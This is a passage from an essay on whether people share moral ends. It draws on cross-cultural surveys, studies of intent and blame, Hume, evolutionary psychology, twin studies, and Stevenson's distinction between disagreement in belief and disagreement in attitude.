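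The same ambiguity affected moral foundations theory, a rival to morality-as-cooperation. The theory originally proposed five universal concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (Kara-Yakoubian, *Decoding morality across cultures*, 2024). The current version has six, which, according to *Separate and unequal*, include treating others equally and, separately, giving people what their actions and contributions merit. Atari and colleagues revised the theory's questionnaire in 2023 after finding that the old one worked poorly outside the West. With a single fairness score, a person who wants equal pay for everyone and a person who wants pay to match output could score alike, although they would disagree about whether the same wage was fair.

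### Harm without bad intent

Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to poison a well. People differ over how much to blame someone who does it by mistake.

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues (2016) put the same stories to people in eight small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and gardeners, and in two Western ones. In one story a man puts insecticide into the local water supply, either knowing it is poison or believing it is safe. In another he takes someone else's bag from a market, on purpose or because it looks like his own. In a third he punches a stranger, for instance because he wrongly but reasonably believes the stranger is attacking his son.

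People in Los Angeles treated such mistakes as an almost complete excuse. People in most of the other societies did not, and in some they judged the mistaken poisoner or puncher to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as one who had acted knowingly. These results do not by themselves show that some cultures care about outcomes and others about intentions.

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against that conclusion, partly from the same data. Every society in the study accepted some reasons as excuses, including self-defence and necessity. Societies differed much more in how they judged particular kinds of offence than in how much weight they gave intentions overall.

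Many people in Madagascar think that incest causes crop failures, accidents and miscarriages, whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same people distinguish sharply between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. If incest did ruin harvests, an outsider might also care less about what the couple knew. The disagreement is largely one of belief about what incest causes, and the underlying end of protecting the community from disaster is an ordinary one.

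In an analysis that Barrett and Saxe describe, however, 16 of the 38 societies with usable records had some rule that imposed the same penalty or compensation for a killing, whatever the killer had intended. Barrett and Saxe point out that such rules often serve to compensate the victim's family, which loses as much from an accident as from a murder. Western law also holds people liable for some harms they neither wanted nor foresaw. So part of the apparent disagreement about blame may come from people answering different questions, one about what the killer deserves and the other about what the family is owed.

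Disagreement about the mistaken poisoner is harder to explain away. People who blame him heavily may think he should have checked, which is a belief about how much care was possible. Or they may give more weight to deterring carelessness near drinking water than to sparing someone who meant no harm. The published ratings fit both explanations.

### Nine behaviours in 25 countries

Most disputes that divide countries today concern matters the seven rules barely cover. For example, Curry and colleagues leave open whether their theory can explain rules about chastity and fidelity. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) published the results in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as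 Morally Bad*. The table gives the percentage of adults who called each behaviour unacceptable.

| Behaviour | Lowest | Median country | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53 (France) | 77 | 92 (Indonesia, Turkey) |
| Using marijuana | 19 (Canada) | 52 | 91 (Indonesia) |
| Gambling | 27 (Canada) | 49 | 89 (Indonesia) |
| Viewing pornography (not asked in India) | 20 (Japan) | 49 | 85 (Indonesia, Nigeria) |
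| Having an abortion | 5 (Sweden) | 32 | 93 (Indonesia) |
| Homosexuality | 5 (Germany, Sweden) | 28 | 96 (Nigeria) |
| Drinking alcohol | 7 (Australia, Sweden) | 24 | 83 (Indonesia) |
| Getting a divorce | 4 (Sweden) | 12 | 65 (India) |
| Using contraceptives | 1 (Sweden) | 8 | 48 (India) |

Affairs are the only behaviour on the list that at least half of adults in every country condemn. They also most clearly wrong a particular person, which may be why agreement about them comes closest to the agreement found for the cooperative rules.

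If a Swede and a Nigerian were chosen at random, there is about a 91 per cent chance that only one of them would condemn homosexuality. In Pew Research Center's data, with every country weighted equally, differences between countries account for about a third of the variation in condemning homosexuality, but only about 6 per cent of the variation in condemning affairs. For Schwartz's abstract values, the share is typically only 2 to 12 per cent.

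Some of the gap could come from how Pew collected the answers. Interviewers spoke to people face to face in the five countries that condemned homosexuality most, and by telephone in Germany and Sweden. A Nigerian who saw nothing wrong with homosexuality might well not say so to an interviewer in person. But concealment would have to be extremely common to explain the whole gap between 5 and 96 per cent.

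People in the same country often disagree too. In the United States, 47 per cent say abortion is wrong, so two Americans chosen at random have about an even chance of disagreeing about it. South Africans are split almost as evenly on homosexuality.

A country can also be stricter than another on one issue and more permissive on a different one. Swedes are far more tolerant of abortion than Americans are, but 59 per cent of Swedes condemn marijuana, compared with 23 per cent of Americans. Younger adults are generally more relaxed than older people about pornography, alcohol and homosexuality, but in Canada 85 per cent of those under 40 condemn affairs, compared with 73 per cent of older people. If all these differences came from some people caring more about morality than others, the same groups would be much more consistently strict across issues.

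Religion explains part of the variation. People who say religion is very important to them condemn most of these behaviours more often. But among Christians, 7 per cent in Sweden and 40 per cent in Spain call abortion wrong, compared with majorities in the United States and in the African and Latin American countries surveyed. Among Muslims, the share is 93 per cent in Indonesia and about a third in Israel. A person's religious affiliation is therefore not enough to predict whether they will call abortion wrong, though people with the same affiliation may believe quite different things.

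None of this shows that Swedes and Nigerians have different final ends, because Pew asked for verdicts, not reasons. One Nigerian may condemn homosexuality only because he thinks God forbids it. Another may value the traditional family for its own sake. A third may care about both family tradition and personal freedom, as many Swedes do, but put tradition first. All three would give the interviewer the same answer. Evidence or argument might change the first man's mind, but there is no obvious reason why it should change the minds of the other two.

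People can also think badly of one another's morals without disagreeing about standards. The United States was the only country where more adults rated their compatriots' morals as bad (53 per cent) than as good (47 per cent), although nine in ten Americans agree that affairs are wrong. Democrats gave worse ratings than Republicans. Respondents may have been thinking of people who reject their standards, or of people who accept those standards but don't live up to them.

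### How much more a friend counts than a stranger

The Global Universalism Survey comes closest to measuring a ranking directly. Cappelen et al. put the $1,000 question to 63,788 people in 60 countries, which together have 85 per cent of the world's population. Interviewers, nearly all by telephone, told respondents to assume that the two recipients had the same standard of living. In two questions, drawn at random from five, one recipient was a stranger from the respondent's country and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In a final question, one was a compatriot and the other was someone from anywhere in the world.

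To turn a split into a ranking, Cappelen et al. use a simple model. Let α_G be the weight a respondent gives to the welfare of the person from their own group, and α_S the weight they give to the stranger's. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of money, so that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The respondent then chooses shares x_G and x_S, which add up to 1, to make

α_G ln(x_G) + α_S ln(x_S)

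as large as possible. At the best split, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, which means that α_G/x_G = α_S/x_S. Therefore

x_G = α_G / (α_G + α_S).

Someone who gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger will divide $1,000 into $667 for the friend and $333 for the stranger. Respondents gave their own group about 63 per cent on average. By the same arithmetic, a person who gives a group member $634 and a stranger $366 counts the group member about 1.7 times as much as the stranger. A person who gives the stranger only $200 counts the group member four times as much.

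These ratios depend on the assumption that benefit rises with the logarithm of the amount received. If the benefit of an extra dollar were instead inversely proportional to the square of the amount already received, the $634 split would imply a ratio of 3 instead of 1.7. An equal split implies equal weights under either assumption. It does not imply generosity, since someone who cared equally little about everyone would also divide the money evenly.

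About 26 per cent of respondents split the money equally every time, and another 17 per cent gave the stranger a fifth or less. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, but nationality accounted for only 8.4 per cent of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation is error. In 11 per cent of decisions people gave less to their own group, in many cases apparently because they or the interviewer had got the question backwards. Cappelen et al. reversed the answers of the 6.8 per cent of respondents who did this most consistently, and most of the results are similar without this correction.

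People across countries agree closely about who comes first. They favoured family more than any other group in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. They disagree about how much extra weight family and friends should get, which is more a difference in priorities than in what people care about at all. The quarter who always split equally give them no extra weight, at least with money.

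Impartiality towards strangers at home does not guarantee impartiality towards foreigners. The two kinds of universalism correlate at only 0.32 across individuals. Western Europeans are especially even-handed between compatriots and foreigners, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East are relatively more even-handed when both recipients are compatriots.

In rich Western countries, graduates give more to strangers than non-graduates do, as Cappelen et al. had predicted from earlier Western data. In low- and middle-income countries graduates give less, and in rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea, there is no clear difference. The difference in giving between people who live in cities and people who don't reverses in a similar way between rich and poor countries. Looking only at Europe and America, one might conclude that educated people everywhere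 treat strangers more like friends.

Universalism also tends to be lower in countries with a history of tight kinship networks, once income is taken into account. Barrett and Saxe report that people in societies with tight kinship also excuse mistakes less when judging blame. Where relatives provide work, credit and protection, favouring them may be partly a means to security. If so, some of the difference in weights is not a difference in final ends, and it might shrink if people could rely on strangers or the state for the same things. But these are correlations and do not show which causes which.

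Cappelen et al. tested one factual explanation, that people favour friends because they think their friends are better people than the average stranger. The researchers asked a random half of the sample what would be morally right, and told some of these respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people. The instruction made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.13). Asking what was right, instead of what people would do, lowered the group's average share by only 0.6 percentage points. So most people who favour their friends seem to think they ought to, and not because they consider strangers less deserving.

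That is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that people disagree about the weights themselves. Respondents may have ignored the instruction, and the instruction did not address other beliefs, such as the belief that everybody does better when friends look after each other.

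## The argument from a common human nature

A defender of the uniformity assumption can reply that surveys like these measure only surface differences. On this view, all human beings have the same nature, and their professed values differ because their circumstances do. David Hume defended one version of this view using history, and evolutionary psychologists have defended another using genetics. Both versions get a good deal right about human nature, but much more is needed to show that people who share a nature also share final ends.

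### Hume on uniformity

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume wrote that human nature "remains still the same, in its principles and operations" in all nations and ages. He therefore advised anyone who wanted to understand the Greeks and Romans to study the French and English. He also argued that if a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, who took pleasure only in friendship, generosity and public spirit, we would call him a liar as confidently as if he had reported seeing centaurs.

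Hume's passage belongs to an argument about free will. He is trying to show that human action is regular enough to predict, not that people share a morality, and predictability requires much less than common ends. He says that ambition, avarice, self-love, friendship and the other universal passions are "mixed in various degrees". People with different mixtures may take opposite sides in a quarrel. Hume also warns against expecting everyone to act alike in the same circumstances, because characters, prejudices and opinions differ. He adds that custom and education mould the mind from infancy into a "fixed and established character".

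Hume took up moral disagreement directly in a later work, *A Dialogue* (1751). A character called Palamedes describes Alcheic, the most admired man in a country called Fourli. Alcheic courts a male student, and he has married his sister, killed his own child, and helped stab to death a friend who had once saved his life. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing ancient Athens, with the murder of Caesar added. The narrator answers by describing modern France as an Athenian might see it, a country where men boast of seducing their friends' wives and kill their friends over an insult.

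In Hume's "A Dialogue," Palamedes concludes that morals rest mainly on custom and fashion. The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south, yet both rise in the same mountain and are driven by gravity, and differ only because the ground slopes differently. An Athenian father who abandons his infant would say he does it out of love, because he thinks the poverty it would inherit is worse than death. The ancients admired Caesar's assassins because they saw no other way to recover liberty from a tyrant, and Hume thinks they would have changed their minds if someone had clearly proved that assassination does harm. He holds that people have only ever praised qualities for being useful or agreeable, either to their possessor or to others. He thinks people disagree because they misjudge what is useful, or because different qualities are useful in different circumstances, as military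 virtues are in wartime.

The cases of the infant and the tyrant are plausible examples of disagreement in belief, but some of Hume's other cases are not. He says the French gave up some domestic happiness for freer company, and that both ends are good and hard to reconcile. He also says custom can bias a young mind towards the useful or the agreeable, or towards qualities that benefit oneself or those that benefit society. People who differ in this way rank the same ends differently. Hume's remedy for mistaken conclusions is "sounder reasoning and a larger experience", but he gives no reason to think that it would produce a single ranking. His example of the two rivers illustrates the difficulty, since the same gravity acts on both and they end in different seas.

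Agreement on his formula is also thin in Sobel's sense, since almost any end is useful or agreeable to somebody.

Palamedes raises one more objection, and Hume's answer to it is weak. The Greek philosopher Diogenes tried to need nobody and was proud of it. The French religious thinker Pascal cultivated humility and self-contempt and, according to Palamedes, embraced hardship for its own sake. Both men won general admiration. The narrator replies that nobody can predict what will please people who lead such "artificial lives", under the influence of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm, just as an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum. This may be fair in Pascal's case if his austerities depended on false beliefs about an afterlife, but it sets aside the many people whose ends come from a demanding religion or philosophy.

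### Why complex machinery must be shared

Hume could point to uniformity but had no explanation of why it should exist. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, offer one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A complex adaptation, such as a womb or the mental machinery behind jealousy, needs many genes to build it, often hundreds or thousands.
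2. Its parts depend on one another, so a person with only some of the genes would have something that works badly or not at all.
3. Sexual reproduction passes on a random half of each parent's genes, which breaks up any large set that only some people carry.
4. Natural selection can therefore build complex adaptations only out of genes that nearly everyone has.
5. The mechanisms of the human mind are mostly complex adaptations, so nearly everyone has the same ones.

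In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each present in 10 per cent of the population independently of the others. Only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, so the genes would almost never do any good and selection would not spread them. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself, and once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that works only alongside A becomes useful too.

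A commenter on the essay correctly objects that B can spread when only 20 per cent of the population has A, provided that B does no harm without it. Selection for B would then be a fifth as strong as if everyone had A, which may be enough. The objection is weaker when more genes are required. A gene that needed five others, each carried by 20 per cent of people, would help only one carrier in 3,125.

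The complex and coordinated differences between men and women are only an apparent exception to a common human nature. Men carry nearly all the genes for building a womb, and a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which set of organs develops.

The argument also has to account for people's great genetic diversity. Tooby and Cosmides think parasites are responsible for much of it. A microbe adapted to one person's proteins will struggle in another person whose proteins are different. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the first house can't eat the other two, but a human occupant finds the same rooms in all three. They also cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 per cent between "races". So the old belief that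 foreigners are a different kind of human being has no basis in genetics.

This is convincing as an argument about machinery. It explains why Hume's traveller would be lying and why a population is very unlikely to have an entire emotion that everyone else lacks. Yudkowsky remarks that anthropologists would hardly think it worth reporting that a newly discovered tribe told jokes and stories, made promises and got jealous. But they would still have to find out what the tribe joked about and what it promised.

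### Bob, Sally and the shared standard

Yudkowsky applied the idea to ethics in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), which answers an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Chappell thought that Yudkowsky's theory had an absurd consequence. When Bob calls abortion wrong and Sally says it isn't, Bob would mean only that his own norms forbid it, and Sally that hers don't, so both statements could be true and the two would not really be disagreeing.

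Yudkowsky replies that a person's morality is like a short computer program with an enormous output, not the list of opinions he would give if asked. Its owner has never seen all of that output, so Bob can be wrong about what his own morality implies. He may have false beliefs about what a foetus is aware of, or he may have formed his idea of what a person is while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may still be biasing his judgement even though he now rejects its influence. If Bob and Sally have the same program, or similar enough ones, at least one of them has made a mistake about a question they share.

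This view is closer to the convergence assumption than to uniformity. Yudkowsky accepts that a better understanding of consciousness could change which things Bob describes as ends in themselves, so the final ends that people now profess may well differ. He claims that they would differ much less after correction.

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines one machine built only to make paperclips and another built only to make pencils. These machines have nothing to argue about and are merely "different optimization processes". He considers this an extreme thing to say about a fellow human being. He suggests that even a psychopath shares our standard if the psychopath, fully informed, would take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill if his own ability to care were damaged. One commenter objects that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares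 about people. Yudkowsky answers that he meant a damaged ability, not a missing one. This defends his example but doesn't address a person who doesn't care at all and doesn't want to.

His considered position is more modest than the essay may suggest. In the discussion below the essay, he says he does not claim that all humans would end up with the same moral standard, only that people usually underestimate their psychological unity. He limits the claim to values that people would enforce on others, which excludes a taste for pepperoni pizza and, in his own case, any view about sexual orientation. Coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, is designed partly to handle the possibility that people want different things. He is therefore defending a presumption that one's opponent shares one's standard, and much of the support for it comes from genetics.

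### How the same machinery can produce different ends

Another commenter on the essay describes a "something maximiser", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it is given. If one machine is given a paperclip and an identical machine is given a pencil, they will have different goals from then on, and no fact about pencils would give the first machine a reason to switch to making them.

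Human beings may be partly like this. Everyone has the capacity for language, but people speak different languages. Similarly, a universal tendency to become attached to a group, or to absorb an ideal of honour, could leave people attached to different groups and different ideals. The commenter asks whether it is better to die with honour or to live on in disgrace, and expects people from different cultures to disagree. The example shows that identical machinery does not guarantee identical ends. It does not show that experience actually fills in human ends, since many local customs are only means, as Hume's cases illustrate.

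Simple traits can also vary in degree under the genetic argument. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone has the same complex mechanism for aggression but that small genetic differences alter how easily it is set off, so that some people have a "shorter fuse". They expect such differences in nearly every observable feature of the mind, and allow that natural selection may have made some averages, such as the threshold for anger, slightly different between populations. Pity presumably varies in the same way. This is a serious problem for the inference to shared ends, because many moral disputes are about degree. Someone who counts a friend four times as much as a stranger and someone who counts them equally could have the same mental mechanisms.

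Selection can also keep a mixture of types in existence, as the biologist John Maynard Smith showed with a model of "hawks" and "doves". Two animals compete for something worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, while a dove backs down from a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*. If *p* is the share of hawks, the average payoffs are

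hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

These are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. If an injury does four times as much harm as the prize does good, the population settles at one quarter hawks, because hawks do better than doves and increase when they are rarer than that, and do worse and decline when they are more common.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that such types can coexist and deny only that large sets of genes could distinguish them, since reproduction would scramble the sets. They think a single genetic switch could determine a person's type, but that the person's situation usually does, for instance by making people aggressive where others victimise the passive. On this account people still share the same machinery, but whether a gene or a rough childhood made someone a hawk hardly matters to the question of shared ends. A better objection is that hawks and doves both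 want the prize and differ only in how they pursue it, so the model does not by itself show a difference in final ends.

Finally, universal desires can set people against each other, as with the parents competing for school places. The desire for high status does so even more reliably, because one person can rise only if another falls. Tooby and Cosmides stress that evolution selects for whatever helps individuals and their relatives to reproduce, whether or not it promotes social harmony. Jealousy is one of their main examples of a universal mechanism, and sharing it does not help two rivals for the same partner get along. A common human nature therefore provides less support for a moral community to the extent that it consists of self-directed desires like these.

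### Twin studies of values and attitudes

Identical twins usually have more similar values than fraternal twins, which we would not expect if differences in values came entirely from upbringing and circumstances. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found that identical twins had the higher correlation in most studies and for most values. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, looked for the same pattern in 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. They also cite several earlier studies that suggest a genetic contribution to differences in values.

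Studies have estimated how much genes and environment contribute to variation in two political attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for collective security and established conventions over social change. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a hierarchy of groups that favours one's own. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) reports that earlier studies attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in authoritarianism to genes and 10 to 30 per cent to environments that twins share. For social dominance, the averages were about 30 per cent for genes and 10 per cent for shared environments. The remainder comes from experiences that twins do not share and from measurement error.

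The simplest way to get such estimates uses the fact that identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. If *A* is the genetic part of the variation and *C* the part due to shared environment, identical twins should correlate at *A* + *C* and fraternal twins at *A*/2 + *C*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*A* = 2(*r*<sub>identical</sub> − *r*<sub>fraternal</sub>)

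*C* = 2*r*<sub>fraternal</sub> − *r*<sub>identical</sub>.

In one earlier study that Kandler and colleagues cite, the correlations for authoritarianism, corrected for measurement error, were .88 for identical and .60 for fraternal twins. The formulas give 56 per cent for genes and 32 per cent for shared environment. For social dominance the correlations were .66 and .62, which give only 8 per cent for genes and 58 per cent for shared environment.

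These figures need adjusting because people tend to marry people with similar attitudes. The twins' parents correlated at .45 on authoritarianism and .42 on social dominance. If couples with similar attitudes also tend to have similar genes for those attitudes, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, so the formulas underestimate the effect of genes and overestimate the effect of shared environment.

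For this reason Kandler and colleagues included parents and other siblings in their study of 1,440 German twin families. They found that both genes and non-genetic transmission from parents influenced authoritarianism, but that parents' non-genetic influence on social dominance was negligible. They had expected genetic influence to grow between the ages of about 15 and 27, as young people choose their own surroundings, but it did not change significantly. The study measured each attitude with only four questions, and the answers were not strongly correlated, so the exact size of each influence is uncertain.

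The choice of model also matters. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that habits and ideas passed from parent to child can produce the same family resemblances as genes. Separating the two influences requires special assumptions or data on adopted children.

Even an accurate heritability estimate would not show whether people have fixed differences in their ends. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. Tooby and Cosmides point out that having two legs has a heritability of zero, even though genes produce legs, because virtually everyone is born with two. So an attitude can be 40 per cent heritable and still come from psychological mechanisms that everyone shares but that vary slightly from person to person.

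Heritable traits can still change. Kandler and colleagues suggest that young adults with an inherited leaning towards conservatism may choose news and friends that confirm it. If so, part of the genetic effect works through what people read and hear, and different news might weaken it. The questionnaires also measure beliefs along with ends. One item for social dominance reads "If some groups kept to themselves, we would have fewer problems", which is a prediction that evidence could refute.

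Twin studies suggest that circumstances don't explain all differences in values. Fraternal twins usually grow up in the same home, country and decade, yet their values differ more than those of identical twins. Identical twins also differ, despite having the same genes and the same parents. A common upbringing probably wouldn't be enough to give everyone the same values.

### Whether people revise their ends in the same way

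A defender of unity can concede most of this and still offer a better argument, that people perhaps share a way of revising their ends. They imagine themselves in another person's place, notice inconsistencies, and give up aims they come to see as products of prejudice. Their present ends would then be provisional, and people who started with different ends might finish with the same ones. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a program that has not finished running and Hume's confidence in wider experience.

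Whether the argument from a common human nature works depends on how much people's values after reflection still reflect the values they started with. Suppose one person gives a friend four times as much weight as a stranger, and another weighs them equally. If human nature moves both people halfway towards a ratio of 2 to 1 each time they reflect, then after five rounds their ratios will be about 2.06 and 1.97, and nobody could tell from their views where they had begun. But suppose that reflection removes only factual errors and inconsistencies. If both people are already consistent and well informed, they will stay at 4 and 1 however long they think. The two people share a method of revision in both cases, but the method itself determines where they end up only in the first.

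The genetic argument doesn't indicate which case is closer to the truth. The something maximisers also have identical machinery, and it would never make them converge. The method of revision could itself vary in degree, since some people feel others' distress more strongly when they imagine it, or defer more readily to authority.

A related difficulty is that the influence of Bob's upbringing on his view of abortion counts as an error only because he now rejects that influence. A man with the same upbringing who still endorses its influence could apply the same test, discard every influence he considers illegitimate, and keep his Christian values.

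Yudkowsky gives one good reason not to take present differences at face value. In his discussion of Bob and Sally, he writes that Archimedes surely thought Syracuse, his city, had hugely important philosophical differences with the Romans attacking it, and that hardly anyone today could name one. Differences that seem fundamental to the people involved can look minor to later generations. But Rome took Syracuse by force, so later generations may have forgotten the differences without anyone having resolved them.

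## Disagreement about facts and disagreement about ends

People who disagree may want different things or only believe different things. The distinction matters because evidence can correct a false belief but may not change a person's ends. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) gave the standard account of how the two kinds of disagreement are connected.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

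In Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), two people want to spend an evening together, one at the cinema and the other at the symphony. One points out that Greta Garbo is on at the Bijou, and the other replies that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. They may believe each other, so they need not disagree in belief. But they can't both get the evening they want, and each is trying to change what the other wants. Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest" and, in later work, "disagreement in attitude".

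Moral disputes usually involve disagreement about both facts and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes his example of a union and a company arguing over whether the company ought to raise wages. They may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford, but they also want different things. Stevenson thought that this clash of attitudes dominates the argument, determining which facts are relevant and when the argument is over. If the company says that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, though true, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants now. Once both sides favour the same wage, they will stop arguing, even if they still disagree about the cost of living.

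Science can therefore settle every moral dispute only if it can bring people to agree on all the facts and if agreement on the facts always brings agreement in attitude. Stevenson considered the second condition a useful working assumption, since it leads people to look for the factual errors behind their quarrels, but he saw no evidence that it was true. Differences in temperament, early training or social position might keep two people in disagreement even if they shared every true belief. He did not claim to know how often this happens. His conclusion was still unwelcome in the 1940s, when the atrocities of the war were fresh in people's minds, and it was apparently why Yale denied him tenure.

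Stevenson also noticed that two sides who cannot agree on wages may both prefer arbitration to a stalemate. They then agree in attitude about the procedure, though they still want different wages. Engelhardt's moral friends can similarly rely on a common authority.

### Beliefs as probabilities, ends as utilities

A simple model from decision theory keeps the two ingredients apart. Suppose a person scores each act by its expected utility:

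EU(act) = Σ *p*(outcome | act) × *u*(outcome)

Here *p* is how likely the person thinks an outcome is if they perform the act, and *u* is how much they want that outcome. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and the person prefers the act with the highest score. The probabilities represent beliefs and the utilities represent ends.

Evidence changes a person's probabilities but not her utilities, provided that the description of each outcome includes everything she cares about. "The council builds a shelter" is not a full description, since how much she wants the shelter will depend on who sleeps there, what it costs and perhaps whether the council broke a promise in order to build it. News about any of these can change how much she wants the shelter, but only by changing how likely she thinks each fully described outcome is. The model assumes that her utilities for those outcomes stay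 fixed, which is not an empirical finding about people.

In the easiest cases, evidence about the facts ends the dispute. Ann and Ben both want their town to prosper. Building a flood barrier would lower the town's welfare by 8 units, and the barrier would raise it by 20 if it worked. Ann thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it will work, so she scores it 0.7 × 20 − 8 = 6 and supports it. Ben thinks the chance is 20 per cent, so he scores it 0.2 × 20 − 8 = −4 and opposes it. Then a trial in a neighbouring town persuades both that the chance is 60 per cent, so both score the barrier at 4 and support it. They would both support it even if their estimates still differed, as long as each estimate was above 8/20, or 40 per cent.

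People may also agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Stevenson imagines a sympathetic person and a cold one arguing about a public dole. Suppose the dole costs taxpayers 8 and brings the recipients 12, and both people know this. Ann, the sympathetic one, counts the recipients' welfare fully and scores the dole at 12 − 8 = 4. Ben, the cold one, gives it half weight and scores the dole at 6 − 8 = −2. They have no factual question left to investigate. Stevenson also describes a boy who agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but still wants to play.

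But people with different ends can reach the same verdict. If the dole brought the recipients 20 instead of 12, Ben would score it at 2 and join Ann in supporting it, even though he would still care about the recipients only half as much as she does.

For the same reason, learning new facts can create a dispute. Suppose a policy costs a group 8 and gives it 10, and everyone believes it also gives strangers 10. A person who counts only the group scores the policy 10 − 8 = 2, and a person who counts everyone equally scores it 10 + 10 − 8 = 12, so both approve. Then they learn that strangers will lose 15 instead. The first person's score is still 2, but the second person's falls to 10 − 15 − 8 = −13, so the second person now opposes the policy.

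Most people are somewhere between these two. If a person gives members of the group a weight of 1 and strangers a weight of *w*, the score is 2 + 10*w* before the news and 2 − 15*w* after it.

| Weight given to strangers | Score if strangers gain 10 | Score if strangers lose 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | −1.75 |
| 0.5 | 7 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 12 | −13 |

Before the news, everyone who wishes strangers no harm approves of the policy, so we can't tell from their agreement how much they care about strangers. Afterwards, only people who give strangers a weight below 2/15 still approve, meaning they count a member of the group more than seven and a half times as much as a stranger. The news can therefore divide people who had agreed, which counts against the expectation that knowledge brings people together.

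A verdict alone doesn't show which beliefs and ends produced it. Ann's support for the barrier came from a 70 per cent chance of gaining 20, which gives a score of 14. A 35 per cent chance of gaining 40 would have given the same score. To find out whether two people differ in their beliefs or in their ends, a researcher has to ask about the beliefs separately, or change them and see whether the verdict changes too.

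The model also leaves out a common way of winning moral arguments. Stevenson points out that the sympathetic person might describe the suffering of the poor so movingly that the cold one starts to care. He calls this persuasion, as opposed to giving reasons, and sees nothing shameful in it. In the model, persuasion would raise the weight Ben gives to the recipients. But a moving description may also contain information. If Ben had never understood what it is like to be hungry, part of what looked like coldness was ignorance, and his original score of −2 used a figure he did not really grasp. It is hard to separate learning what hunger is like from coming to care about it, and the more of the change one counts as learning, the more plausible the convergence assumption looks.

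### Whether cultural differences are really factual

Some psychologists and philosophers think that moral differences between cultures are mostly differences of belief or circumstance. The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that people judge an act by its meaning, which can differ between societies. According to Duncker, people in biblical times usually borrowed because they were in desperate need, so charging interest exploited their misery and counted as a sin. In a capitalist economy, he argued, people borrow to invest, and interest gives the lender a fair share of the profit. On this view, lending at interest became a different act, while people's attitude to exploitation stayed the same. Many people who see nothing wrong with a mortgage still condemn lenders who charge desperate borrowers extortionate rates, which supports Duncker's view.

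The psychologist Solomon Asch made a similar argument in his textbook *Social Psychology* (1952). Brandt (1967), in *Ethical Relativism*, calls it an excellent critique of the evidence for relativism and gives an example in which one society approves of children killing their parents at a certain age and another is horrified. The first society may believe that a parent's welfare in the afterlife depends on it. Both could then accept the principle that children should treat their parents in whatever way the parents' long-run welfare requires. Brandt calls a disagreement "fundamental" only if it would remain when both sides agreed completely about what the act is like, and this disagreement might disappear.

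The two societies in Brandt's example have conflicting beliefs about what happens after death, so at least one of them is wrong. In Duncker's example, the ancient critic of usury and the modern banker may both be right, each about the loans they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions polygamy as a similar case, since people might accept it in one society and reject it in another because conditions differ, while agreeing on more basic principles.

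These examples show how a moral difference can come from a factual one, but not that most moral differences do. Any two cultures differ in hundreds of beliefs, so a determined observer can nearly always find one that would explain a difference in their morals. The observer also has to show that people hold the moral view because of the belief. If a society kills its old people for the sake of their afterlife, members who stop believing in it should start to object to the killing. If they do not, the killing probably has some other explanation, such as a shortage of food.

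Experimenters can test this more directly by changing the assumed facts and keeping the act the same. *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (Wainryb, 1991) examined the role of "informational assumptions", or beliefs about how the world works, in moral judgement. For example, someone who thinks that spanking teaches children to behave may accept it, while someone who thinks that it only hurts them may not, though both want children to turn out well. If people change their verdict when an experimenter asks them to suppose that spanking teaches nothing, their original verdict probably depended partly on the belief that it does.

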